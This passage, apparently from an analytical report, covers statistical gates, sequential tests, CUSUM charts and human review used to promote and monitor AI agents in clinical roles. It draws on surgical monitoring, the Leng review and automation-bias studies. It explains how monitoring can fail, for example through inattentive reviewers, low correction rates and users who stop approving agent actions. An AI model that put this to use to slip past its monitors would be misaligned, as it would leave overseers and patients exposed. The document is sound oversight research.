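| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first gate is a fairly rough test, since an agent that passes with four disagreements could have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. The second gate separates good agents from mediocre ones much better, but by then the agent's decisions take effect before anyone reviews them. An agent with a true rate of 2% has a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where it would make about 500 decisions before its tenth disagreement ruled out passing the second gate.

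Retries would weaken the gates further. An agent with a 3% rate has a 13% chance of passing the first gate in one attempt, 34% if allowed up to three attempts, and 50% if allowed up to five. An institution that allows retries should count the failed attempts too, unless the developer has changed the agent between attempts.

A disagreement is also different from a harm, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion to report adverse health outcomes every month, separately from its agreement rates. Only the 1,000 cases in the second stage are much use for estimating harm, because in the first stage a physician can stop a bad decision before it reaches the patient. If none of those 1,000 patients came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.3%. An agent that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 on average would have a 37% chance of seriously harming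 none of them. An agent can therefore meet a strict requirement on agreement while there is little evidence about harm, so an institution needs a separate limit for each.

### Deciding as the cases come in

Testing every agent on a fixed number of cases wastes effort on agents that are obviously good or bad. But checking the results after every case and stopping as soon as they look convincing produces far more errors than you might expect.

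In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplants after a run of deaths. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme. At the end of the series, three tests indicated that the death rate was too high and four did not. An ordinary significance test is supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but repeating it after every operation in a series of that length would raise the rate to 17%. If someone chooses the test after seeing bad results, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate. The same problem arises when a company announces that its agent is ready on the day its figures happen to peak.

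The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allows a check after every case while keeping both kinds of error under control. The institution names an acceptable failure rate *p*₀ and an unacceptable one *p*₁. It then keeps a running score, starting at zero:

- each failure adds ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀);
- each success adds ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)), which is a small negative number.

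Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting an agent at the acceptable rate, and β the tolerated chance of promoting one at the unacceptable rate. The institution promotes the agent if the score falls to ln(β / (1 − α)), rejects it if the score rises to ln((1 − β) / α), and otherwise continues the evaluation.

Suppose a 1% disagreement rate is acceptable, 3% is not, and the chance of each kind of error is 5%. Each disagreement then adds 1.10 to the score and each agreement subtracts 0.0204. The agent is promoted if the score falls to −2.94 and rejected if it rises to 2.94. An agent with no disagreements is promoted after 145 cases. One disagreement delays promotion to 200 cases, and two delay it to 254. Three in the first 20 cases lead to rejection. On average, the test would take about 290 cases for an agent with a true rate of 1% and about 200 for one at 3%. A gate with a fixed number of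 cases would need about 520 for the same error rates. Legion's first gate uses 250, so its error rates are higher, at 11% and 13%.

### Watching for decline

After promotion, an institution needs to know whether the agent has got worse. Continuing the running score would work badly, because past agreements would offset new disagreements. After 1,000 agreements in a row the score would be about −20, and an agent that suddenly got worse could have 18 disagreements before the score returned to zero.

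A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, give the version that adjusts for each patient's risk:

*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ)

Here *m*ₜ is ln(*R* / (1 − *p*ₜ + *Rp*ₜ)) if patient *t* dies and ln(1 / (1 − *p*ₜ + *Rp*ₜ)) if the patient survives. In both formulas, *p*ₜ is the patient's expected risk of death, and *R* is the increase in the odds of death that the chart is designed to detect, often a doubling. With *R* = 2, the death of a patient whose risk was 1% adds 0.68, and the death of one whose risk was 20% adds 0.51. The chart therefore penalizes a surgeon less for losing a high-risk patient. An agent's chart could treat difficult requests in the same way if the institution can estimate their difficulty reliably.

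In simulations, Steiner and Woodall added six deaths in a row after 93 patients. The CUSUM signalled every time, but an older chart, which lets credit build up, signalled 32% of the time.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied related methods to three medical track records. One belonged to Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. It could also have raised an alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol, where too many babies had died, once national figures for 1991 came out. The results of a London heart surgery team that operated on adults did not differ significantly from those expected.

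The 12-year range for Shipman is at least as important as the early date. The statistical method was available and cheap, but nobody was collecting death rates for family doctors' patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) also describes a later trial run on 1,009 family doctors, in which 12 triggered an alarm, including Shipman. Many patients of the other 11 had died in care homes, which probably explained those doctors' figures. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the cases but poor grounds for a verdict.

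Monitoring many things at once produces more false alarms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) discusses a system that watches more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the system would produce about 200 of them. A hospital that charts an agent separately for every drug, clinic and type of error will have the same problem on a smaller scale.

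### Setting the alarm

A lower alarm limit catches a decline sooner but demotes good agents more often. The table shows this trade-off for a CUSUM with the same scores as the example above, in which 1% is acceptable and 3% is not. The averages are calculated and approximate.

| Alarm limit | Cases between false alarms, if the true rate stays at 1% | Cases before an alarm, once the true rate is 3% |
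|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1,200 | 140 |
| 3.3 | 4,000 | 210 |
| 4.4 | 13,000 | 300 |

Each step up cuts false alarms to about a third and adds fewer than 100 cases to the delay, which is worthwhile for a busy agent. With the middle limit, a surgeon who operates 200 times a year would have a false alarm every 20 years, while an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would have one every four days.

Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Poloniecki and colleagues set up a CUSUM that would average 3,662 operations between false alarms at a death rate of 15%. They report that it would detect a rise to 20% after an average of 29 operations. This must be a mistake, because reaching their limit in 29 operations would take 15 deaths. Their settings imply a delay of roughly 270 operations.

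These delays are measured in reviewed cases. If physicians review a 5% sample, as Doctronic's agreement permits in its last phase, an alarm that needs 210 reviewed cases will come after about 4,200 decisions. At a 3% rate, physicians would have disputed about 126 of those if they had reviewed them all. An institution that cuts its sample to save time also delays the alarm, and should calculate by how much.

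The same kind of chart can support promotion. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) built one for newborns' health scores that signals if the odds of a low score rise by 50% or fall by half. For an agent, the limit for promotion should normally be harder to reach than the one for demotion, because a mistaken promotion exposes patients or clients to a worse agent with fewer people watching, while a mistaken demotion takes up reviewers' time.

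### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for professional work in general. The agent first observes a particular human expert. It then produces drafts that the expert reviews in full, next does work that the expert approves before it has any outside effect, and finally works independently under monitoring. It moves through these tiers separately for each skill.

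The rule relies on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a human had to correct. Above the first tier, the agent moves up only if:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- the correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling;
- enough of the outputs pass a quality threshold, where a validated scoring tool exists;
- a human explicitly authorises the move.

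Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit or when unfamiliar inputs make the agent too uncertain. The agent must then meet all the conditions again to return to the higher tier. Requiring a human decision only for promotion is sensible, because the person may be busy when the agent starts to fail.

The first condition is less sensible. An agent that never needs corrections can't satisfy it, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady rate of 1% satisfies it by chance a little less than half the time. Most of the rule's usefulness comes from the ceiling, but Weber and Taneja do not say what the ceiling should be or how many outputs a batch should contain. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, used another AI model to score output quality. It did not test whether the rule promotes the right agents.

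Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious flaw. Few corrections may mean that the agent is good or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewer notices one error in five, the correction rate will be 1%, and the agent would pass Legion's first gate 89% of the time.

One recommended way to monitor reviewers is to use seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors among the agent's outputs. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and corrects 1.5% of the agent's real outputs, the agent's true error rate is suggested to be about 2.5%. With only 20 planted errors, though, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. An institution that uses corrections as evidence for promotion needs to measure its reviewers almost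 as carefully as its agent.

### When 1,000 cases count as 200

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent. This is often a fair approximation across a profession, because one nurse's misreading of a guideline affects only that nurse's patients. But copies of one AI model share any misreading, so every patient in the same situation may get the same wrong decision.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m* similar ones, and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then

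effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose an agent has handled 1,000 renewals in 50 groups of 20, where the cases in each group involve the same drug and complication. If the correlation within groups is 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208. If the agent made no errors, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1.4% instead of 0.3%. If the correlation were 1, the agent would do equally well or badly throughout each group, and the 1,000 cases would count as only 50.

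An institution doesn't need the correction if it draws test cases at random from exactly the requests the agent will later receive. It can then estimate the average error rate in the ordinary way, even though the copies share their faults. But pilots rarely sample this way. Their cases come from a few clinics over a few months, and some drugs appear much more often than others. Spreading 1,000 cases across many situations is therefore better than collecting another 1,000 of the most common kind.

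Shared errors also limit the value of having a second AI check the first. Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe Knight and Leveson's test of this idea with 27 versions and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If failures had been independent, a typical pair would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but coincident failures were far more common.

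Language models also seem to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model may still catch some mistakes, but to estimate how many will get through, an institution should measure how often both models are wrong on the same case rather than multiply their error rates.

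### Evidence after an update

A surgeon's record stays relevant from year to year because surgeons change slowly. But after an agent is updated, the institution has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

Restarting the count after every update would be safe but impractical, and it might discourage developers from fixing faults. One compromise is to give old cases less weight. If an agent has 10,000 clean cases from the previous version and 250 from the new one, and the institution counts each old case as a tenth of a new one, the agent has the equivalent of 1,250 clean cases. The institution must use judgement to set the weight, but it can inform that judgement by running both versions on stored cases. If the versions answer 120 out of 10,000 cases differently, clinicians can concentrate on those 120. They should also sample the rest, since both versions may be wrong in the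 same way.

US device regulation takes a more formal approach. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the agency approves a predetermined change control plan when it reviews the original device, the manufacturer can later make certain changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects.

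Such a plan is attractive for reserved roles because the developer commits to a test before knowing whether the new version will pass it. The plan might specify which stored cases the new version must handle, the largest acceptable increase in errors, and a period of closer supervision afterwards. It would work well for adding a drug or retraining on recent records, but less well for replacing the general-purpose model underneath the agent, because nobody can list in advance everything that might then behave differently. After such a replacement, the agent should usually return to an earlier gate.

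The FDA has not decided how to handle products built on such models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for views on generative AI in medical devices, including how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### Catastrophes too rare to count

The rule of three becomes impractical when the harm that matters most is very rare. Kalra and Paddock showed this for driverless cars with the exact version of the rule, *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence required and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

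| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's fleet has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, but only after regulators had admitted it. The 275 million figure also applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

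*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection hardly affects these figures, because the calculation for 275 million miles does not use one, and 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, typical of flight controls, that software have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy of software that just met this requirement would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. In one set of experiments, the last fault engineers would have to find before a program met the standard would take tens or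 hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system takes one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A developer could likewise run a prescription-renewal agent on thousands of stored requests in an hour, but somebody would also have to establish whether each answer was right. At five minutes per case, checking the 30,000 renewals needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a physician 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

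Other specialists differ on how far testing can go. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case and that ignoring such measurement can miss chances to reduce risk, but agrees that it will not be practical everywhere. Both positions are compatible with using these methods only for common errors, such as disputed renewals, and not for disasters.

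An institution can guard against disasters better by limiting what the agent can do than by requiring more clean cases. No practical number of clean cases would show that an agent will prescribe a fatal overdose less than once in ten million renewals. A pharmacy system that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum can prevent most such overdoses, and engineers can test that simple check far more thoroughly than they can test the agent. Kalra and Paddock similarly advise regulators to expect uncertainty to remain at release and to design rules that provide for gathering evidence and change as it arrives.

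## Whether supervision catches errors

Gates, agreement rates and automatic demotion all depend on a human reviewer noticing bad decisions. If reviewers miss most errors, prior review does little to protect patients, and the record makes the agent look better than it is. Professions have relied on supervision for far longer than AI developers have, so developers can learn something from their experience.

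### Quotas, distances and hours

American states that do not let nurse practitioners work independently usually require a written agreement with a physician. Some also specify what the physician must do. Tennessee has required physicians to review at least 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days. Missouri has required 10% every 14 days, and for some years it also required the two to work within 75 miles of each other.

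Other states grant independence after a fixed amount of practice under an agreement.

| State | Hours before independence |
|---|---|
| South Dakota | 1,040 |
| Minnesota | 2,080 |
| New York | 3,600 |
| Illinois | 4,000, plus 250 hours of further training |
| Arkansas | 6,240 |

A full-time year is about 2,080 hours, so South Dakota requires six months, Minnesota one year and Arkansas three. Much of the variation probably reflects what each legislature could agree on, since nurses in Arkansas presumably don't take six times as long to become safe as nurses in South Dakota. Like the mileage conditions for driverless cars, these rules require an amount of work but no particular result.

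Chart quotas are better suited to judging a practitioner than to protecting individual patients, because the physician usually reads the chart after the patient has gone home. Suppose a nurse practitioner makes four serious errors a month. A physician who reads a random 20% of the charts has a 59% chance of reading at least one that contains a serious error. If the physician recognises only half of the errors in the charts they read, the chance of finding any falls to 34%.

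There is little sign that these rules improve outcomes. *Does the Regulatory Environment Affect Nurse Practitioners' Patterns of Practice and Quality of Care in Health Centers?* (Kurtzman, Barnow and colleagues, 2017) compared nurse practitioners' visits in states that did and did not let them practise independently, and found no significant differences on nine measures of quality, use of services and referrals. Supervision may still be useful, because health centres may supervise closely whatever the law says, and a physician who has signed an agreement may hardly supervise at all. A rule that barely changes practice will have little effect on outcomes. The same problem arose in the states that dropped supervision of nurse anaesthetists.

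In some collaborative practice agreements, nurses seem to be paying physicians for a signature more than for a working relationship. In *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, Martin and Alexander (2019) surveyed advanced practice nurses and found that some paid physicians more than $6,000 a year for an agreement, and a few paid up to $50,000. The fee gives the physician a reason not to find fault, though it doesn't prove that the physician does nothing in return. There seems to be no reliable count of how many agreements exist only on paper.

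### The Leng Review

The most thorough recent inquiry into a supervised profession comes from Britain. Physician associates usually train for two years after a science degree, work under a doctor and cannot prescribe. Anaesthesia associates do similar supervised work in operating theatres. The National Health Service (NHS) began employing small numbers of both in the early 2000s, but physician associates multiplied after 2015 and now number more than 3,500 full-time equivalents. A 2023 workforce plan proposed a further large expansion.

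By then, several patients had died after physician associates treated them. In 2022 Emily Chesterton, 30, twice saw a physician associate at a London general practice and believed she was seeing a doctor. She died of a blood clot in the lung that the associate had not recognised. Susan Pollitt, 77, died in 2023 after a physician associate at an Oldham hospital inserted an abdominal drain and the hospital left it in for 21 hours instead of about six.

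Doctors also objected to the government's plan to expand a profession with much shorter training while resident doctors, who are still in training, faced growing competition for specialist posts. By autumn 2024, people on all sides regularly called the debate toxic, and there were reports of bullying at work. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng, a former head of the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, to find out whether the roles were safe and effective.

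*The Leng review* (2025) found no randomised studies in any setting. Many of the other studies covered only a few associates or a single hospital, and few accounted for how ill the patients were or how closely the associates were supervised. One of the better studies, in emergency departments, was too small to detect a change of less than 50% in the share of patients who came back within a week. Coroners' reports on preventable deaths named hospital physician associates more often than expected for the number employed, but records of "never events", which are serious and avoidable mistakes, named them less often. On balance, associates performed about as well as doctors who were in their first two years after medical school.

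Leng declined to conclude from this that associates could safely replace doctors, because the associates in the studies had doctors supervising them. The same reasoning applies to the trials in which nurses could call on a doctor, and to any record an agent builds under prior review.

The review gathered a good deal of evidence about how supervision worked, but most of it was opinion. Doctors said supervisors regularly caught potential safety incidents, but the review had no count of how many they caught or missed. Many supervisors had no training for the task and no time set aside for it. Resident doctors were unsure who should sign off an associate's work, and sometimes did it themselves informally. In one hospital study, senior doctors were less likely to review a treatment plan from a physician associate than one from a doctor two years out of medical school, although the associate was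 the one who legally needed supervision.

Among staff who currently supervised anaesthesia associates, 62% were very or extremely confident that the associates received enough supervision, compared with 19% of staff who had never supervised one. Current supervisors know the arrangements best, but they are also rating their own work. Opinions about the job itself differed even more. In primary care, 98% of physician associates thought it appropriate for associates to diagnose illness, compared with 29% of the doctors who had worked with them.

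Leng found no convincing reason to abolish either role or to leave them unchanged, and made 18 recommendations. These bear most directly on supervision:

- Physician associates should become "physician assistants", with clothing and badges that distinguish them from doctors.
- They should not see undifferentiated patients, meaning those whose problem nobody has yet diagnosed, except under national protocols.
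- They should work in a hospital for at least two years before moving to general practice or mental health.
- Each should have a named doctor who takes overall responsibility, and doctors should get training and time to supervise.
- Safety systems should record the staff group involved in each incident.

The new title is partly a safety measure. Relatives of patients who died told Leng that they would have sought further help if they had known that no doctor was involved. Patients also check the care they receive, but only if they know who is providing it. This is a good argument for telling patients when an agent has made a decision.

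The limit on undifferentiated patients reduces the need for supervision by restricting associates to cases where a doctor has already done the hardest part. It is based mainly on expert judgement and on what is known about associates' training, which is weaker in diagnosis. Leng acknowledged the gaps in the evidence but wrote that "now is not the time to defer to the wisdom of future research". The review would also let associates gain responsibilities, possibly including prescribing, after formal certification.

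Streeting (2025) accepted all 18 recommendations on the day of publication. According to SSLMCs' *The Leng Review*, a summary for general practitioners, the government asked NHS organisations to rename the associates immediately and withdraw them from triage and from seeing undifferentiated patients. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, replied in *The Leng Review exposes “catastrophic failures in NHS leadership”* (2025) that the recommendations did not protect patients adequately. Registration with the General Medical Council, which also regulates doctors, becomes compulsory for both professions in December 2026. Employers could change titles and rotas within weeks. Training thousands of supervisors and freeing their time will take longer and cost more, but it is the change most likely to affect how many errors they catch.

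### When the AI is wrong

Experimenters can test supervision by deliberately giving reviewers wrong advice and counting how many accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%, which shows that expertise is only a partial defence. These figures probably don't apply to a real clinic, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones to build trust, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

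People trained to use AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases if they wished, and about 70% did. The group given sound advice scored 84.9%, while the group whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, the second group scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

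An AI that misses something can mislead people as much as one that raises a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% when they used an AI that had failed to flag those cancers.

Reviewers often check an AI's sources to guard against its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered a question, saw the AI's answer with its citations, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI contradicted a physician's correct answer and its citations did not seem to support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When the citations did seem to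 support the AI's answer, physicians kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Requiring agents to cite their sources would therefore help reviewers on average but make some of the worst errors harder to catch.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in only 7% of assessments, but right advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 5%, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this question. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but when they happened, it made the pathologists' estimates less accurate.

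*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy in 12 of those 120, or 10%, which is a good result. Those 12 cases are only 0.2% of all observations, but that figure depends mostly on how rarely the AI was wrong, so an institution that wants to know whether its reviewers are doing their job needs the 10%.

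*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics published in 2026, found no sign that doctors copied the AI's assessments into their own notes. This is evidence that the doctors did not defer to the AI entirely, but the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed an error.

Better warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in half of the cases. Some also saw a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models judged the advice to be. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, so the other models had no reason to share them. Models often share real errors,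 so in practice the traffic light could be green even when the advice is wrong.

Some faults can be seen only by counting results across many cases, so people who review one case at a time miss them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had worked with those alerts every day without anyone establishing these error rates.

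### Fewer errors, less attention

Reviewers pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test with an AI agent. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its user's permission before most actions. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they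 had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, a reviewer who catches one error in seven provides very little protection.

Combining this figure with an assumed 60% catch rate for a more attentive reviewer shows what could happen as an agent improves.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
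| Errors the agent makes | 50 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 60% | 14% |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 1.4 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 8.6 |

Patients are still better off with the better agent. But it makes a fifth as many errors, while its correction rate is about 21 times lower, so a promotion rule based on corrections would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

Oversight also depends on what reviewers are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. The high approval rate is partly justified because most individual commands are harmless. Still, people seem to engage more with a few decisions they understand than with a long series of small ones. An institution could therefore have a pharmacist review an agent's overall plan for a patient's medicines instead of each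 renewal.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

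Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of vigilance. Only 32% of them were made to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were made because it was slow or doing too much. The data also don't show how many errors users missed. For a reserved role, the institution should control how closely an agent is reviewed, because reviewers left to decide may loosen prior review long before the agent passes any gate that would allow it.

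### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the work, and people who leave a task to AI may get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera examines the bowel, before and after their clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, and a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

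*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
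| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after the AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that range.

The studies differ in ways that might explain this. The Norwegian study counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, and in another trial much of the AI's benefit came from finding small growths, so a doctor could get worse at finding them without affecting the Norwegian results. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish clinics were still using it for other patients. A doctor who expects the AI's help on most days may look less carefully on the days without it, which would be a change in habit more than a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach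 and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study covered only six people. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence is mixed and all comes from one procedure. None of these studies tested people whose main job was to review an AI's decisions, and those people would get less practice than these doctors.

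### The dispute over required review

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House adviser, and several co-authors challenged this recommendation in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their paper, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, a human who corrects it will make the results worse. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

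The same week, the American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework, which keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department.

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate with review is then

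*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they overturn right ones. If they correct 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the right decisions, review helps only when more than about 1.6% of the original decisions are wrong.

| AI's error rate | Errors per 10,000 without review | Errors per 10,000 with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 295 |
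| 2% | 200 | 178 |
| 1% | 100 | 139 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 104 |

These reviewers are worth having only if the AI's error rate is above about 1.6%. Emanuel made the same argument to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The argument is sound, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular AI is accurate enough to go without review. In Doctronic's first five months, about 3% of the renewals that the AI recommended were approved by neither of two physicians. If all of those were errors, reviewers like the ones in the table would still have been worth having.

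Most of the direct evidence comes from written cases. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. The counts in Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians using their own judgement, so the physicians would have done better to accept every answer.

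These results support the claim that adding a physician often adds nothing on written cases. They are weaker evidence about required review, because the physicians were solving cases with an AI's help, not deciding whether to stop a finished decision. The study of Google's AMIE is closer to required review, and supervising physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse in 22% of its cases. But actors played those patients, and Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the *JAMA* article's case remains unproven without real-world studies. Emanuel agrees that there are too few such studies and attributes the shortage to a lack of rules about liability and payment. The Swedish breast-screening trial involved real patients, and radiologists with AI did well, but no group had AI alone.

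The AMA's case contains less evidence about errors. Whyte's argument is about what medicine is and who is accountable for it, but a physician can be accountable for a decision without improving it. His chest pain example is a fair warning about tasks that involve examining a patient or acting within minutes, but the five tasks in the *JAMA* article mostly don't involve either. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article in a radiology journal, argues that the most ambitious autonomous systems have shown fundamental limits in use, despite impressive test results. Those limits are a reason to keep physicians available, but not necessarily to have them approve every decision.

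Both sides treat review as a single thing, but an institution can change *c* and *h* by changing how review works. It could let a reviewer stop a decision but require a second opinion before replacing it, which should reduce wrongful overrides. It could also send reviewers only the cases in which errors are common or especially harmful. A reviewer who overturns ten harmless prescription renewals to stop one fatal drug interaction increases the number of errors but probably still helps patients.

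### Testing the reviewers

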